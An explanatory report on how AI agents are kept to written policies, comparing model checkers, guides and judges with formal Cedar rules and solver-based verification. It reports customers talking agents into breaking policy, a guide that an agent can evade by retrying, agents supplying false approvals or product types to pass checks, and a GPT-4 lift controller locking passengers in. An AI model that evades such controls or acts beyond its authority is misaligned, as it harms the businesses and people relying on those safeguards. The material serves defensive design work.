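Language models can apply a policy written in plain English, but not consistently enough to be the only thing protecting a company's money. In 2026 tests with an airline's policy, three models that read the policy themselves handled 46% to 72% of tasks correctly in all four attempts. With a second model guiding them, the range was 62% to 78%. A plain-English policy is still the simplest option for a domain expert because nobody has to turn it into code. A model can also judge matters that code can't, such as whether a customer has a good reason for a late refund.

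### Reading, checking and guiding

The shop's manager could put the refund policy in the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow it. The shop could add a checker, a second model that compares each proposed refund with the policy and blocks those that break it. Or it could add a guide, a model that tracks the whole conversation and prompts the agent with its next step, such as looking up the order date before promising anything.

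Researchers often test these designs on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The agent has a written company policy, chats with a simulated customer, and can look up and change records. Some tasks require the agent to make a change, such as rebooking a flight, and others require it to refuse.

The usual measure is Pass^4, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly in all four attempts. More generally, if the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, its score for that task is:

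> Pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *c*. With four attempts and *k* = 4, the score is 1 if all four succeeded and 0 otherwise. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would average only about 41%. But a company needs its agent to be consistent, because two customers with the same request should get the same answer.

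Kang, Yu and Hwang tested a checker in *PolicyGuard* (2026) and a guide in *PolicyGuide* (2026). The table shows Pass^4 on 50 airline tasks, with the same model acting as both agent and supervisor. It also includes ToolGuard, which checks the agent's calls with ordinary code.

| | GPT 5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the policy itself | 46% | 72% | 48% |
| Code checks (ToolGuard) | 52% | 58% | 44% |
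| Checker (PolicyGuard) | 58% | 78% | 60% |
| Guide (PolicyGuide) | 62% | 78% | 68% |

The checker made the agents better at refusing. With GPT 5.4, the score rose from 75% to 100% on tasks that required a refusal but stayed at 19% on tasks that required a change. A checker can stop a wrong action, but the agent still has to find the right one. The guide raised the score on required changes to 35%, but the score on refusals was 92%, slightly lower than with the checker.

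Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, the guide raised GPT 5.4's average Pass^4 from 0.42 to 0.62. About 70% of that gain came from telecom, where the score rose from 0.19 to 0.61, probably because troubleshooting a phone takes many steps in a fixed order. In retail, the closest match to the shop, the score rose only from 0.60 to 0.61, which could easily be due to chance.

PolicyGuide also needs more than the prose policy. A language model first turns the policy into a flowchart, which the researchers checked by hand. After each customer message, a separate model, the guide, finds the first unfinished step and tells the agent to complete it. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent scored 25% unaided, 35% with a guide that had only the policy's text, and 67.5% with a guide that had the flowchart. Putting the flowchart in the agent's own instructions, without a guide, gave 32.5%.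 Most of the improvement therefore required both the flowchart and the guide.

Even then, the guide can't guarantee compliance. It blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately tried again would succeed. Kang and colleagues call PolicyGuide a "probabilistic aid" and advise against using it as the only control on high-stakes actions.

### Drafting the policy from existing documents

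Companies usually have documents that describe what their software should do, even when they don't have a finished policy for an agent. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) used such documents for two real company applications, one for human resources (HR) and one for a security team. A language model picked out the sentences that limited what each application could accept or produce. The researchers' software then turned these rules into a prompt for another model, which judged each input and output.

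Security engineers wrote their own policies for comparison. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' rules (its recall) for the HR application and 19.4% for the security application. None of the other three models found more than 18% for either application.

Kholkar and Ahuja tested enforcement on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. The best model, GPT-4o, classified between 68% and 73% correctly. They consider this good enough for a first line of defence that passes unclear cases to people. But accuracy gives equal weight to a leaked salary and a needless refusal, so the figure doesn't show how many harmful requests got through. The tests were also small, and newer models would probably do better.

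The engineers deployed the generated policies with minimal changes, which is surprising given how many rules the drafts had missed. A reviewer can easily correct a badly worded rule but may not notice a missing one. An HR manager who reviews such a draft should therefore list the most important rules before reading it.

### How accurate are model judges?

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares model judges with people. Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations from the airline and retail tasks. The agent had done everything correctly in 55, and in 11 it had made a change the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. Several models then judged the same conversations, with and without the policy.

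| Judge | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Correct conversations rejected (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy made no real difference to the weaker model, but it made the stronger one reject most of the good work. A company that tested the stronger model only on known violations would have thought it perfect. Consistent verdicts were not necessarily accurate. Across all 2,160 conversations, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%.

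PolicyGuard's checker probably did better because its task was easier. It judged one action at a time against a checklist of specific requirements, such as whether the customer had confirmed the booking. With the checklist, it raised each agent's score by 6 to 12 percentage points, compared with 2 points when it had only the policy's text, although this difference could be due to chance.

A checker also needs the right evidence. In one of Im's retail tests, a checker rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The software gave the checker only the first 800 characters of the record, and the order's status was at character 950.

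Other researchers train models specifically to judge compliance with whatever policy a user supplies. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 76.8% accuracy on DynaBench, a test of user-defined rules. Some of those rules are as simple as "Never use emojis", according to *SafePyramid* (2026). Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (*AdaGuard*, 2026) report on an unrelated model from the bank Capital One, also called AdaGuard, which achieved an F1 score of up to 88.2% on policies that it had not seen in training. F1 is high only if both recall and precision, the share of alarms that are justified, are high. However, those policies were synthetic, and the model judged users' messages rather than agents' actions.

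Model judges struggle most when a policy forbids something that normally seems harmless. *SingGuard* (2026) reports accuracy between 38% and 57% on a test of such cases. The test concerned unsafe content, but a shop could have the same problem. A refund on a 91-day-old order seems harmless, and the only reason to refuse it is the shop's own rule.

### Does the policy convey what its author wants?

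The best evidence on people who write their own policies comes from lay users. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 smartphone users to describe their privacy preferences in their own words. The users then decided whether apps should have access to data such as their location or photos, and GPT-4o judged the same requests on their behalf.

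GPT-4o matched 66.5% of the users' decisions without the descriptions and 70.4% with them. Agreement ranged from 22% to 100% across users, and for some users the description lowered it. The descriptions were short and general, so a detailed refund policy might help a model more.

The users' first decisions were not always what they wanted, either. When they reviewed cases in which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they sided with the model 49% of the time. But the model explained its reasoning, and those explanations may have persuaded some of them.

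Rewording a policy can change a model's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote a safety policy, and three people confirmed that each new version was equivalent. Moving the exceptions into a separate section at the start changed up to 9.1% of a model's verdicts, on top of the changes seen when the researchers repeated the same question. Repetition alone changed the verdict in up to 6.8% of comparisons, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness.

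The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, handled the rewording, but its verdicts still differed in 6.3% of the repeats. A manager who tidies the refund policy by moving "unless a supervisor has approved" to the top could therefore change some decisions without meaning to.

### Who decides what "a good reason" means?

Suppose the manager writes, "Refund late orders if the customer has a good reason." The model has to decide whether a hospital stay, a long holiday or a forgotten parcel counts as a good reason, and the manager may never find out what standard it set.

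In an extreme example from *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots from letting people come to harm. When a passenger told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked a couple in the lift to protect them. "Harm" could reasonably include infection, but few people would have chosen that reading.

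They also had five models judge real conversations against 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, generally reduced the disagreement, although for some rules only a few of these instructions helped. The manager could do the same by adding that "a good reason" means illness or a delivery problem.

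People disagree about policies as well. Im and the second reader agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether the agent had complied, and in 74% after discussing the criteria. A better model can't fix this because there may be no single correct reading, so the policy's author has to choose one.

### Can a formal rule do any better?

Formal rules avoid vague words, but often by replacing them with something easier to measure. To enforce "a good reason" in Cedar, an engineer might have the agent choose a reason from a list and permit the refund only if it chooses "illness". The agent could then refund anyone who claimed to have had a cold, but not a customer whose mother had died.

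About two-thirds of the requirements in the airline's policy concern what the agent and the customer did or said, such as whether the customer explicitly agreed to a booking. According to Kang and colleagues, one formal system tests such conditions by searching for keywords. If "yes" is a keyword, the system could accept "Yes, but not today" and reject "Go ahead". A model can interpret both replies correctly if it has access to the conversation. When the researchers hid the conversation from a version of their checker, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change.

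Non-programmers have the same difficulty with keywords. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people without programming experience, mostly undergraduates, build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. They had 15 minutes with each method. Filters written in prose caught 23 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than keyword rules did, with similar precision. One participant wanted to remove personal attacks on organisations and listed words for attacks and words for organisations, but the combination didn't capture the relationship between them. However, the prose filters stopped improving much after about five minutes.

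The choice is often between a model that may misread the rule and a formal rule that leaves out part of its meaning. *NOMOS* (2026) points out that enforcement software without judgement carries out a policy's defects exactly as written. This is bad for the customers affected, but the defects are easier to find because the same call fails every time, whereas a model's mistake may appear in one conversation and not in the next.

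| Situation | Prose applied by a model | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a $501 refund | Probably refuses, but could vary | Always refuses |
| The customer gives an unusual reason | Can judge whether it is reasonable | Needs a prepared category |
| The customer is rude or upset | Can take tone into account | Needs a substitute, such as keywords |
| The customer argues for an exception | May give in | Ignores the argument |
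| The company wants proof about every possible call | Can't provide it | Can often provide it |

A model applying a plain-English rule can be persuaded to break it. In tests with manipulative customers on airline tasks, 20% of attacks succeeded against the agent alone, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. A customer can't change a $500 limit written in Cedar by arguing with the agent.

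*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small code checks on an agent's inputs and the database can also raise the share of tasks it completes. ToolGuard, however, lowered Claude's score by blocking too many legitimate changes. The benefit depends on whether the check matches the policy.

The shop could use both methods in the same decision. A model could read the conversation and judge whether the goods were faulty, and a Cedar rule could permit late refunds of up to $50 for faulty goods. If the model got it wrong, the shop would lose at most $50 on that refund.

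## What can automated checking prove about a written policy?

Automated checking can prove that a policy never allows a refund above $500, because it covers every possible request instead of a sample. If the policy allows such a refund, the check can produce an example. But someone first has to state the limit, and the proof covers only the limit as written, even if they meant something else. Without a stated limit, software can find only mistakes within the policy itself, such as two rules that contradict each other.

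### How a solver compares two policies

A policy either allows or refuses each possible request. Two policies written differently mean the same thing if they allow the same requests. In symbolic checking, software translates each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request that one policy allows and the other refuses.

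Suppose an engineer at the shop writes the manager's refund rule as two permit rules:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 500 &&
  context.input.order_age_days <= 90
};

permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.supervisor_approved };
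```

This looks like a fair version of the manager's sentence, with the normal case first and the exception second. But the second rule has no limit on the amount. To find the mistake, the software needs a reference, which here is the correct version with a single permit rule. In logic, the two policies look like this:

> Reference: amount ≤ 500 **and** (age ≤ 90 **or** approved)
>
> Two permits: (amount ≤ 500 **and** age ≤ 90) **or** approved

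The solver first looks for a request that the two permits allow and the reference refuses. Any refund that matches the first permit also satisfies the reference, so the request must match the second. The second permit requires a supervisor's approval, and the reference refuses an approved refund only if the amount is over $500. One solution is an approved $5,000 refund on a 10-day-old order. This is a counterexample, a concrete request for which a policy and its reference give different results.

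The solver then searches in the other direction, for a request that the reference allows and the two permits refuse. The reference only allows refunds of at most $500. If the order is recent, the first permit matches. If it is older, a supervisor must have approved the refund, so the second permit matches. The solver therefore finds no such request and reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. If both searches had ended this way, the two policies would be equivalent, a result that *How We Built Cedar* describes as a guarantee.

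The manager's table of five example refunds would also have exposed the mistake, but only in its last row, the $800 refund. Without that row, the manager would have seen four correct answers. The solver reasons about the conditions themselves, so nobody has to choose the right examples, and it doesn't have to try all 730 million combinations of amount, age and approval.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, describe the same mistake in a policy for paying invoices. Only finance managers may pay invoices, and never outside business hours. The invoice also needs approval, except when the manager is on the company's network. If the policy puts the network exception in a separate permit rule, a manager on that network can pay invoices at night. The researchers fix this with a forbid rule for all payments outside business hours. A forbid rule for refunds over $500 would also fix the shop's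 policy.

### Ceilings, floors and liveness

An exact reference is a lot to ask of a manager, who may be sure about some refunds and undecided about others. Zhou and colleagues use three kinds of check that each need only part of the answer. If *P* is the policy, *R* a reference and *D* the requests that the check concerns, such as all refunds, then the checks are:

> Ceiling: allowed(*P*) ∩ *D* ⊆ allowed(*R*)
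>
> Floor: allowed(*R*) ∩ *D* ⊆ allowed(*P*)
>
> Liveness: allowed(*P*) ∩ allowed(*R*) ∩ *D* ≠ ∅

A ceiling requires the policy to allow nothing beyond the reference, a floor requires it to allow everything in the reference, and liveness requires it to allow at least one request in the reference. The table shows the results of one check of each kind on the faulty refund policy and on a policy that refuses everything.

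| Check | Reference | Two permits | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Refunds of at most $500 | Fails | Passes |
| Floor | Refunds of at most $500 on orders up to 90 days old | Passes | Fails |
| Liveness | Approved refunds on orders older than 90 days | Passes | Fails |

A policy needs both a ceiling and a floor check, because a policy that allows nothing passes any ceiling check and one that allows everything passes any floor check. Liveness is the weakest of the three checks. A policy that allowed late refunds only of exactly $1 would pass the liveness check in the table but be useless to customers. A failed liveness check also comes without a counterexample, because it means no allowed request exists.

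A floor can catch mistakes that are hard to see. In an example from AWS's documentation, a rule that uses `amount < 500` instead of `amount <= 500` stays below the $500 ceiling but fails the floor. The counterexample is a refund of exactly $500, which the rule doesn't allow.

The author has left open the requests between the floor and the ceiling. If the manager says the policy must allow refunds up to $100 and forbid those over $500, a policy with a $300 limit passes both checks. When the floor and the ceiling are the same set of requests, the policy has to allow exactly that set, though an engineer can still write it in several ways.

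Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use these checks to guide a language model that writes Cedar policies. If a policy fails a ceiling check, their software prompts the model to tighten it, and if it fails a floor check, to loosen it. The prompt includes a counterexample if the solver has one. The software also proves that no request it covers causes an error, which could disable a forbid rule.

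The software can also check whether requirements conflict before anyone writes a policy. Suppose the manager said that loyal customers always get their refund and that no refund may exceed $500. An $800 refund to a loyal customer would then be both required and forbidden. No policy could satisfy both requirements, so the manager would have to choose between them.

Even a short requirement needs several checks. Zhou and colleagues' invoice rule needed two floors, two ceilings and one liveness check, and the 5,800 requirements in their main dataset averaged 7.65 checks.

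### From Zelkova to Cedar

Researchers were analysing access policies with logic by 2005. Hughes and Bultan later used a solver to compare policies, but they checked only a limited range of requests and could miss differences outside it. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), removed that limitation with Zelkova, a tool for the older language that controls access to AWS accounts. As in the newer work, Zelkova users can state requirements as policies that set an upper or lower bound on the access allowed.

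In one example, two policies control access to a folder of course files. The first lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets everyone read the whole folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova proves that the second policy allows everything the first one does. It also allows more, because the exception covers only students, so anyone else on the internet can read the answers. A lecturer who tested the second policy with one student and one assistant would have seen nothing wrong.

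Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS already ran it many millions of times a day. But it returned "unknown" if the solver ran out of time or the policy used a feature it could not handle. It also didn't yet show users a concrete request that explained the result. Backes and colleagues listed that feature as future work.

AWS designed Cedar to avoid the first problem by leaving out features that are hard to analyse, such as general loops. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a translation into logic that is sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the solver finds no difference between two policies, none exists. Completeness means that every difference it reports is real. Decidability means that some procedure always reaches an answer. Completeness required extra constraints. Without them, the solver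 could report a false difference that depends on team A belonging to team B while team B belongs to team A, which Cedar does not allow. On the paper's example policies, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

In 2024 the proofs that the translation was sound and complete were written by hand. AWS has since completed computer-checked versions, according to its *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025), which announced a free toolkit for these comparisons. The proofs do not cover the engine that decides an agent's real requests, which is a separate program. AWS tests that engine by comparing it with a mathematical model of Cedar on large numbers of random inputs, and by 2024 this testing had found nearly two dozen bugs.

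### Checks that need no reference

Automated checking can find some faults in a policy without knowing what its author wanted. AgentCore looks for them when it translates a manager's English into Cedar, and again when an administrator attaches the finished policies to the Gateway. If it finds one at the second stage, it rejects the change and describes the problem. The first three examples in the table come from AWS, and the other two apply AWS's checks to the shop.

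| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule allows everything | Discounts for orders of at least 100 items, or of fewer than 100 |
| A rule allows nothing | Refunds for customers who are both gold and platinum members |
| A forbid rule cancels a permit rule | Gold members may have refunds under $100, but another rule forbids them any refund under $500 |
| A permit rule is redundant | Refunds up to $200, when another rule already permits refunds up to $500 |
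| The policies refuse every use of a tool | The agent has a tool for cancelling orders, but no rule permits it |

The redundancy check may be the most useful of these for a domain expert. A manager who wants to lower the limit from $500 to $200 might add a permit rule for $200 and leave the old rule in place. The new rule would change nothing, because one matching permit is enough to allow a request. A warning that the new rule is redundant would show the manager that Cedar does not work the way they assumed. But the software can't distinguish this mistake from harmless duplication, so a person still has to read the warning.

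The faulty refund policy passes every check in the table. Neither of its permit rules allows all refunds or none, neither makes the other redundant, and there is no forbid rule to conflict with them. Only someone who knows that the $500 limit also applies to approved refunds can see the error. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that turns agents' instructions into Cedar and uses similar checks. Its strict checks cover syntax, the schema and contradictions, so the language model that reviews the policy would have to catch the missing limit. This matters in practice because language models now write valid Cedar almost every time but often get the meaning wrong.

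Software can also summarise a policy for a person to judge. AWS found that many Zelkova users could not state formally what makes a policy correct. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?" The software it describes, which AWS sells as IAM Access Analyzer, turns a policy into a short list of findings that together cover every request the policy allows. If a user accepts every finding, the whole policy is acceptable. Checking the original rules one at a time does not guarantee this, because each rule's effect depends on the others.

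Such a summary of the faulty refund policy would include the line "any refund that a supervisor has approved". The manager might well notice that it mentions no amount. The proof guarantees that the list is complete, but the manager still has to judge each line.

### Comparing an edit with the old version

Once a company has a policy it trusts, it can compare each edit with that version. For each kind of request, Cedar Analysis, a toolkit AWS released in 2025, reports whether the new policy is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. Incomparable means that each version allows some requests the other denies.

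AWS's bulk-discount rule, which became looser when someone added a condition to its `unless` clause, shows why a careful reader needs this help:

> Old: quantity ≥ 50 **and not** limited edition
>
> New: quantity ≥ 50 **and not** (limited edition **and** quantity > 200)

The extra condition narrows the exception, so the new rule also allows discounts on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items. AWS reports that Cedar Analysis labels the discount tool "more permissive" and the refund tool, which the edit didn't change, "equivalent".

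Edits can also make a policy stricter by accident. In another AWS example, a photo-sharing site has one rule that lets people see their own photos and other people's public ones. A developer splits it into separate rules to make it easier to read, and adds a forbid rule for private photos. Because forbid overrides permit, owners can no longer see their own private photos, and the comparison returns "less permissive". The developer then moves the restriction into an `unless` clause on the rule for public photos, and the comparison returns "equivalent".

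These labels show that a policy has changed, but not which requests are affected. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents software that describes the affected requests in a readable pattern. In the paper's user study, the software raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a change.

Comparing a policy with its old version also misses any mistake that was already there. If the shop's two faulty permits were in use and an engineer tidied them without changing their effect, the result would be "equivalent", and the agent could still refund $5,000.

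### When the reference is wrong

A policy can pass every check and still be wrong if the checks misstate what the author wanted. AutoCedar measured this with 200 written requirements that already had correct policies. Its software first derived floors and ceilings from each requirement, with a language model as the reviewer, and then wrote a policy to satisfy them. All 197 policies it completed passed their checks, but 19 differed from the correct policy because their checks were wrong. In 16 of the 19, a floor required access that the correct policy denies. In two, a ceiling ruled out legitimate access, and one had both faults.

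The schema can cause mistakes that no later check will find. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, band members may download their own band's album. If the schema records only that someone has the role "band member", the rule lets a member of any band download it. Every check has to use the same schema, so none can distinguish the album's own band members from those of other bands. The shop would have the same problem if its schema recorded that a supervisor had approved a refund but not which order the approval was for. An approval to refund a kettle could then be used to refund a fridge, and the solver would still report a perfect match.

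Checks can also miss actions that nobody mentioned, because AutoCedar creates checks only for actions that the written requirements allow or restrict. A policy could pass every check on refunds while a careless permit rule also let the agent cancel orders. The shop could close this gap with a ceiling that rules out every tool the shop hasn't listed.

These checks consider one request at a time, so they don't cover limits on totals. Three $400 refunds would each pass a $500 ceiling, even though they add up to $1,200. Zhou and colleagues excluded from their dataset rules that depend on unrecorded history or overall totals, since a single Cedar request doesn't contain that information.

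### When the inputs are wrong

A solver proves how a policy responds to its inputs, but those inputs may be false. The danger for the shop's refund rule depends on where each input comes from and what happens to it afterwards.

| Input | Who supplies it | What happens if the model enters a false value |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's identity | The login system | The model can't change it |
| The refund amount | The model | The payment system pays the amount that the rule checked |
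| The age of the order | The model | A late refund can go through without approval |
| The supervisor's approval | The model | A late refund can go through without approval |

A false value can pass the checkpoint if the rule allows it, and AWS's argument that the checkpoint rejects unexpected inputs does not cover this case. In one of AWS's discount rules, the model supplies the product types. If it describes a limited-edition vase as ordinary kitchenware, the `unless` clause does not apply and the discount goes through.

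The same is true of a 90-day refund limit in another AWS example. AWS says the rule will deny any refund issued more than 90 days after the order date. The rule takes the current time from the system but the order date from the tool call, so AWS's claim is correct for the date the model enters, which may differ from the actual order date.

To find out how much a rule depends on the model entering true information, the shop can assume that the model could enter any order age and any approval. The correct refund rule would let it refund an order of any age, but never more than $500 at a time. The faulty version with two permits would let it make refunds without any limit, as long as it entered that a supervisor had approved.

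A cap on the amount holds even if the model is mistaken or an attacker has misled it, but the 90-day limit is only as reliable as the source of the order date and the approval.

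## How accurately do language models turn written policies into enforceable ones?

Leading language models almost always write valid policies, but those policies often don't match the requirements. In a September 2026 test with 375 requirements, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar at least 97% of the time, yet only about a third of their policies passed every check. Other studies report scores above 90%, mostly because they use simpler inputs or less demanding measures.

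### From a sentence to a rule

Most systems translate a requirement in five steps. The table shows the shop manager's sentence at each step: "The agent may refund up to $500, but not on orders older than 90 days unless a supervisor has approved."

| Step | What happens to the sentence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The model picks out the action, the limit, the age condition and the exception | It applies the exception to the limit as well |
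| Match | It links "orders older than 90 days" to the input `order_age_days` | The schema has no such input, or two similar ones |
| Write | It writes the rule in Cedar | It puts the exception in a separate permit rule |
| Validate | Software checks the rule against the schema and looks for logical errors | The rule is valid but wrong |
| Repair | The model receives the errors and tries again | It fixes one error and introduces another |

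According to AWS, a model in AgentCore writes a Cedar rule, and software checks it against a schema built from the tools' descriptions. If the rule is valid, Cedar Analysis looks for logical errors, such as a rule that allows everything or one that can never apply. When a check fails, the model uses the findings to correct the rule. AWS says this significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

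The loop can't repair a rule that is consistent but wrong, such as the two-permit refund policy that let an approved $5,000 refund through.

AWS's newer tool for Dogwood, which extends Cedar to rules about earlier actions, starts from a whole document. According to AWS, it splits the text into individual rules and sets aside those it can't express, such as "Agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest". It translates the rest and sends any compiler errors back to the model for a limited number of rounds. The compiler checks only that a policy parses and that its names exist in the schema.

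AWS's documentation page *StartPolicyGeneration* describes a tool that translates written policies into enforceable ones for "both technical and non-technical users". It tells users to review each policy and try it in log-only mode before using it, and warns that complex cases may need more work.

### 375 requirements, one attempt each

Zhou and colleagues ran the strictest of the recent tests as part of RAISE, a method for training models to write Cedar. They started with hand-written outlines of 44 kinds of work, such as approving invoices, each with its own roles, records and actions. Software combined these with restrictions and exceptions, such as a rule that nobody may approve an invoice they created. GPT-5.5 then wrote each combination as a plain-English requirement.

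AutoCedar, also running on GPT-5.5, turned the English into a schema, a correct policy and a set of ceiling, floor and liveness checks. The researchers kept only scenarios whose policy passed these checks. They collected 5,800 scenarios this way and set aside 375 for the test. Each model received a requirement and a schema, and had one attempt without feedback.

| Model | Valid Cedar | Share of all checks passed | Policies that passed every check |
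|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 68.7% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 72.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 45.1% | 22.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained with RAISE | 99.2% | 79.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 79.7% | 58.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained with RAISE | 99.7% | 80.8% | 48.0% |

The Qwen models are openly available and small, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Before training, they received a longer prompt that explained Cedar's syntax, because almost none of the policies they wrote with the ordinary prompt were valid. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 could clearly write Cedar, so their failures came from the logic of the requirements.

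### A payment policy that passes four checks out of five

A policy in this test counts as correct only if it passes every check, and the scenarios average more than seven checks each. A model that had an independent 70% chance of passing each check would pass all seven only about 8% of the time. The actual scores are much higher because mistakes cluster, with some policies entirely right and others failing several checks. Claude Opus 5 passed more individual checks than GPT-6 Astra but got fewer whole policies right.

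The network exception in the faulty invoice policy also lifts the business-hours limit, which shows why the researchers score this way. For requests from finance managers, the table compares this policy with the correct one.

| Business hours | Corporate network | Invoice approved | Correct policy | Faulty policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | yes | no | allow | allow |
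| yes | no | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | **allow** |
| no | yes | no | refuse | **allow** |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |

The faulty policy is right in six of the eight cases and passes four of its five checks. With partial credit it would score 80%, even though it lets a manager on the company's network pay an unapproved invoice at midnight. A score of zero is harsh, but a company couldn't safely use the policy.

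Partial credit also rewards refusing too much, because 54% of the checks in the dataset are ceilings, which a policy can pass by refusing every request. Many of the failed policies would still handle most ordinary requests correctly, so a score of one-third doesn't mean that a model's policies decide two-thirds of requests wrongly.

### Did the English settle the answer?

Some of the failures may be disagreements about what the English meant. For publication, Zhou and colleagues reworded the invoice requirement to state explicitly which cases to allow and which to deny. The original wording must have left more open to interpretation, and other requirements in the test may do the same.

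A written rule can forbid some actions without specifying which ones must be allowed. For example, "Payments may be issued only during business hours" rules out payments at night, but it doesn't require every daytime payment to go through. AutoCedar has a language model decide whether each such rule sets an upper limit on what the policy may allow, a lower limit on what it must allow, or both. Another model that interprets the rule differently can write a defensible policy and still fail a check.

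GPT-5.5 got 38.1% of the policies entirely right, more than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, even though only 82.9% of its policies were valid. The researchers left it out of their comparison because it had helped to build the dataset. The older model may have done better partly because it was being marked on its own interpretation of the English.

However, ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the failures. When AutoCedar's developers compared its policies with known correct ones, about one in ten was wrong because of faulty checks. If the rate were similar here, a perfect model would score around 90%. But Zhou and colleagues reviewed only a sample of their scenarios for agreement between the English and the checks, so the rate here is uncertain.

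### What training and feedback add

Most of the trained models' improvement came from 4,386 example requirements paired with correct policies, which raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 42.9%. Practice on another 1,039 requirements, with hints from failed checks, added 4 percentage points, or 15 more correct policies out of 375. The researchers trained each model only once, so part of that small gain could be luck.

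The trained models beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on test requirements that came from the same 44 outlines and the same software as the training requirements. Training may have taught them how GPT-5.5 interprets ambiguous sentences, as well as how to write Cedar. On CedarBench, a separate set of 221 scenarios, the smaller trained model got 43.4% right, and only 66.5% of its policies were valid. Nobody tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 on that set.

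A model that specialises in one company's rules can do far better. The researchers invented an organisation with a fixed schema and six actions, such as reading, sharing and approving documents. After its first round of training, the smaller model got only 7.8% of this organisation's policies right. After further training on 1,024 of the organisation's requirements, it got 94.9% of new ones right. This is encouraging for a company whose rules change often but whose tools stay the same. However, few companies have a thousand written requirements with verified policies, and a real company's documents would be less uniform.

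Specific feedback helps even without more training. When the smaller model failed, the researchers showed it descriptions of the failed checks and any counterexamples, then asked it to try again.

| Feedback to the smaller model | Policies that passed every check |
|---|---|
| None, first attempt | 42.9% |
| Only told that the policy had failed | 45.3% |
| Failed checks and counterexamples, one round | 64.0% |
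| Failed checks and counterexamples, two rounds | 67.7% |

A second attempt alone barely helped, so most of the gain came from the details. But the same checks supplied those details and graded the result. The shop could get this benefit only if someone had already written checks such as "never refund more than $500". AgentCore's loop works without such checks, so its feedback can't reveal that the limit is missing.

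### Real sentences, and tests that the system writes itself

Studies with shorter, more natural text report higher scores. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) present a system that translates sentences such as "Nurses are allowed to read prescriptions" into Rego. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source program for access decisions. They tested the system on 485 statements from ACRE, an existing collection of access rules.

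The system accepted 389 of 485 statements and produced code that compiled for 371 of them, or 95.3%. In tests the system generated for each policy, 82.2% of the compiled policies allowed what they should, and 98.9% refused what they should. These percentages exclude statements that failed at an earlier stage. The 305 policies that passed the allow tests are only 63% of the original 485 statements.

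The refusal tests are also easy, because a policy that refuses everything passes them. When fixed rules, rather than a language model, generated the tests, the pass rate on the allow tests fell to 62.1%. The researchers mostly blame the tests for these failures. They may be right, but then the scores measure the tests as well as the policies.

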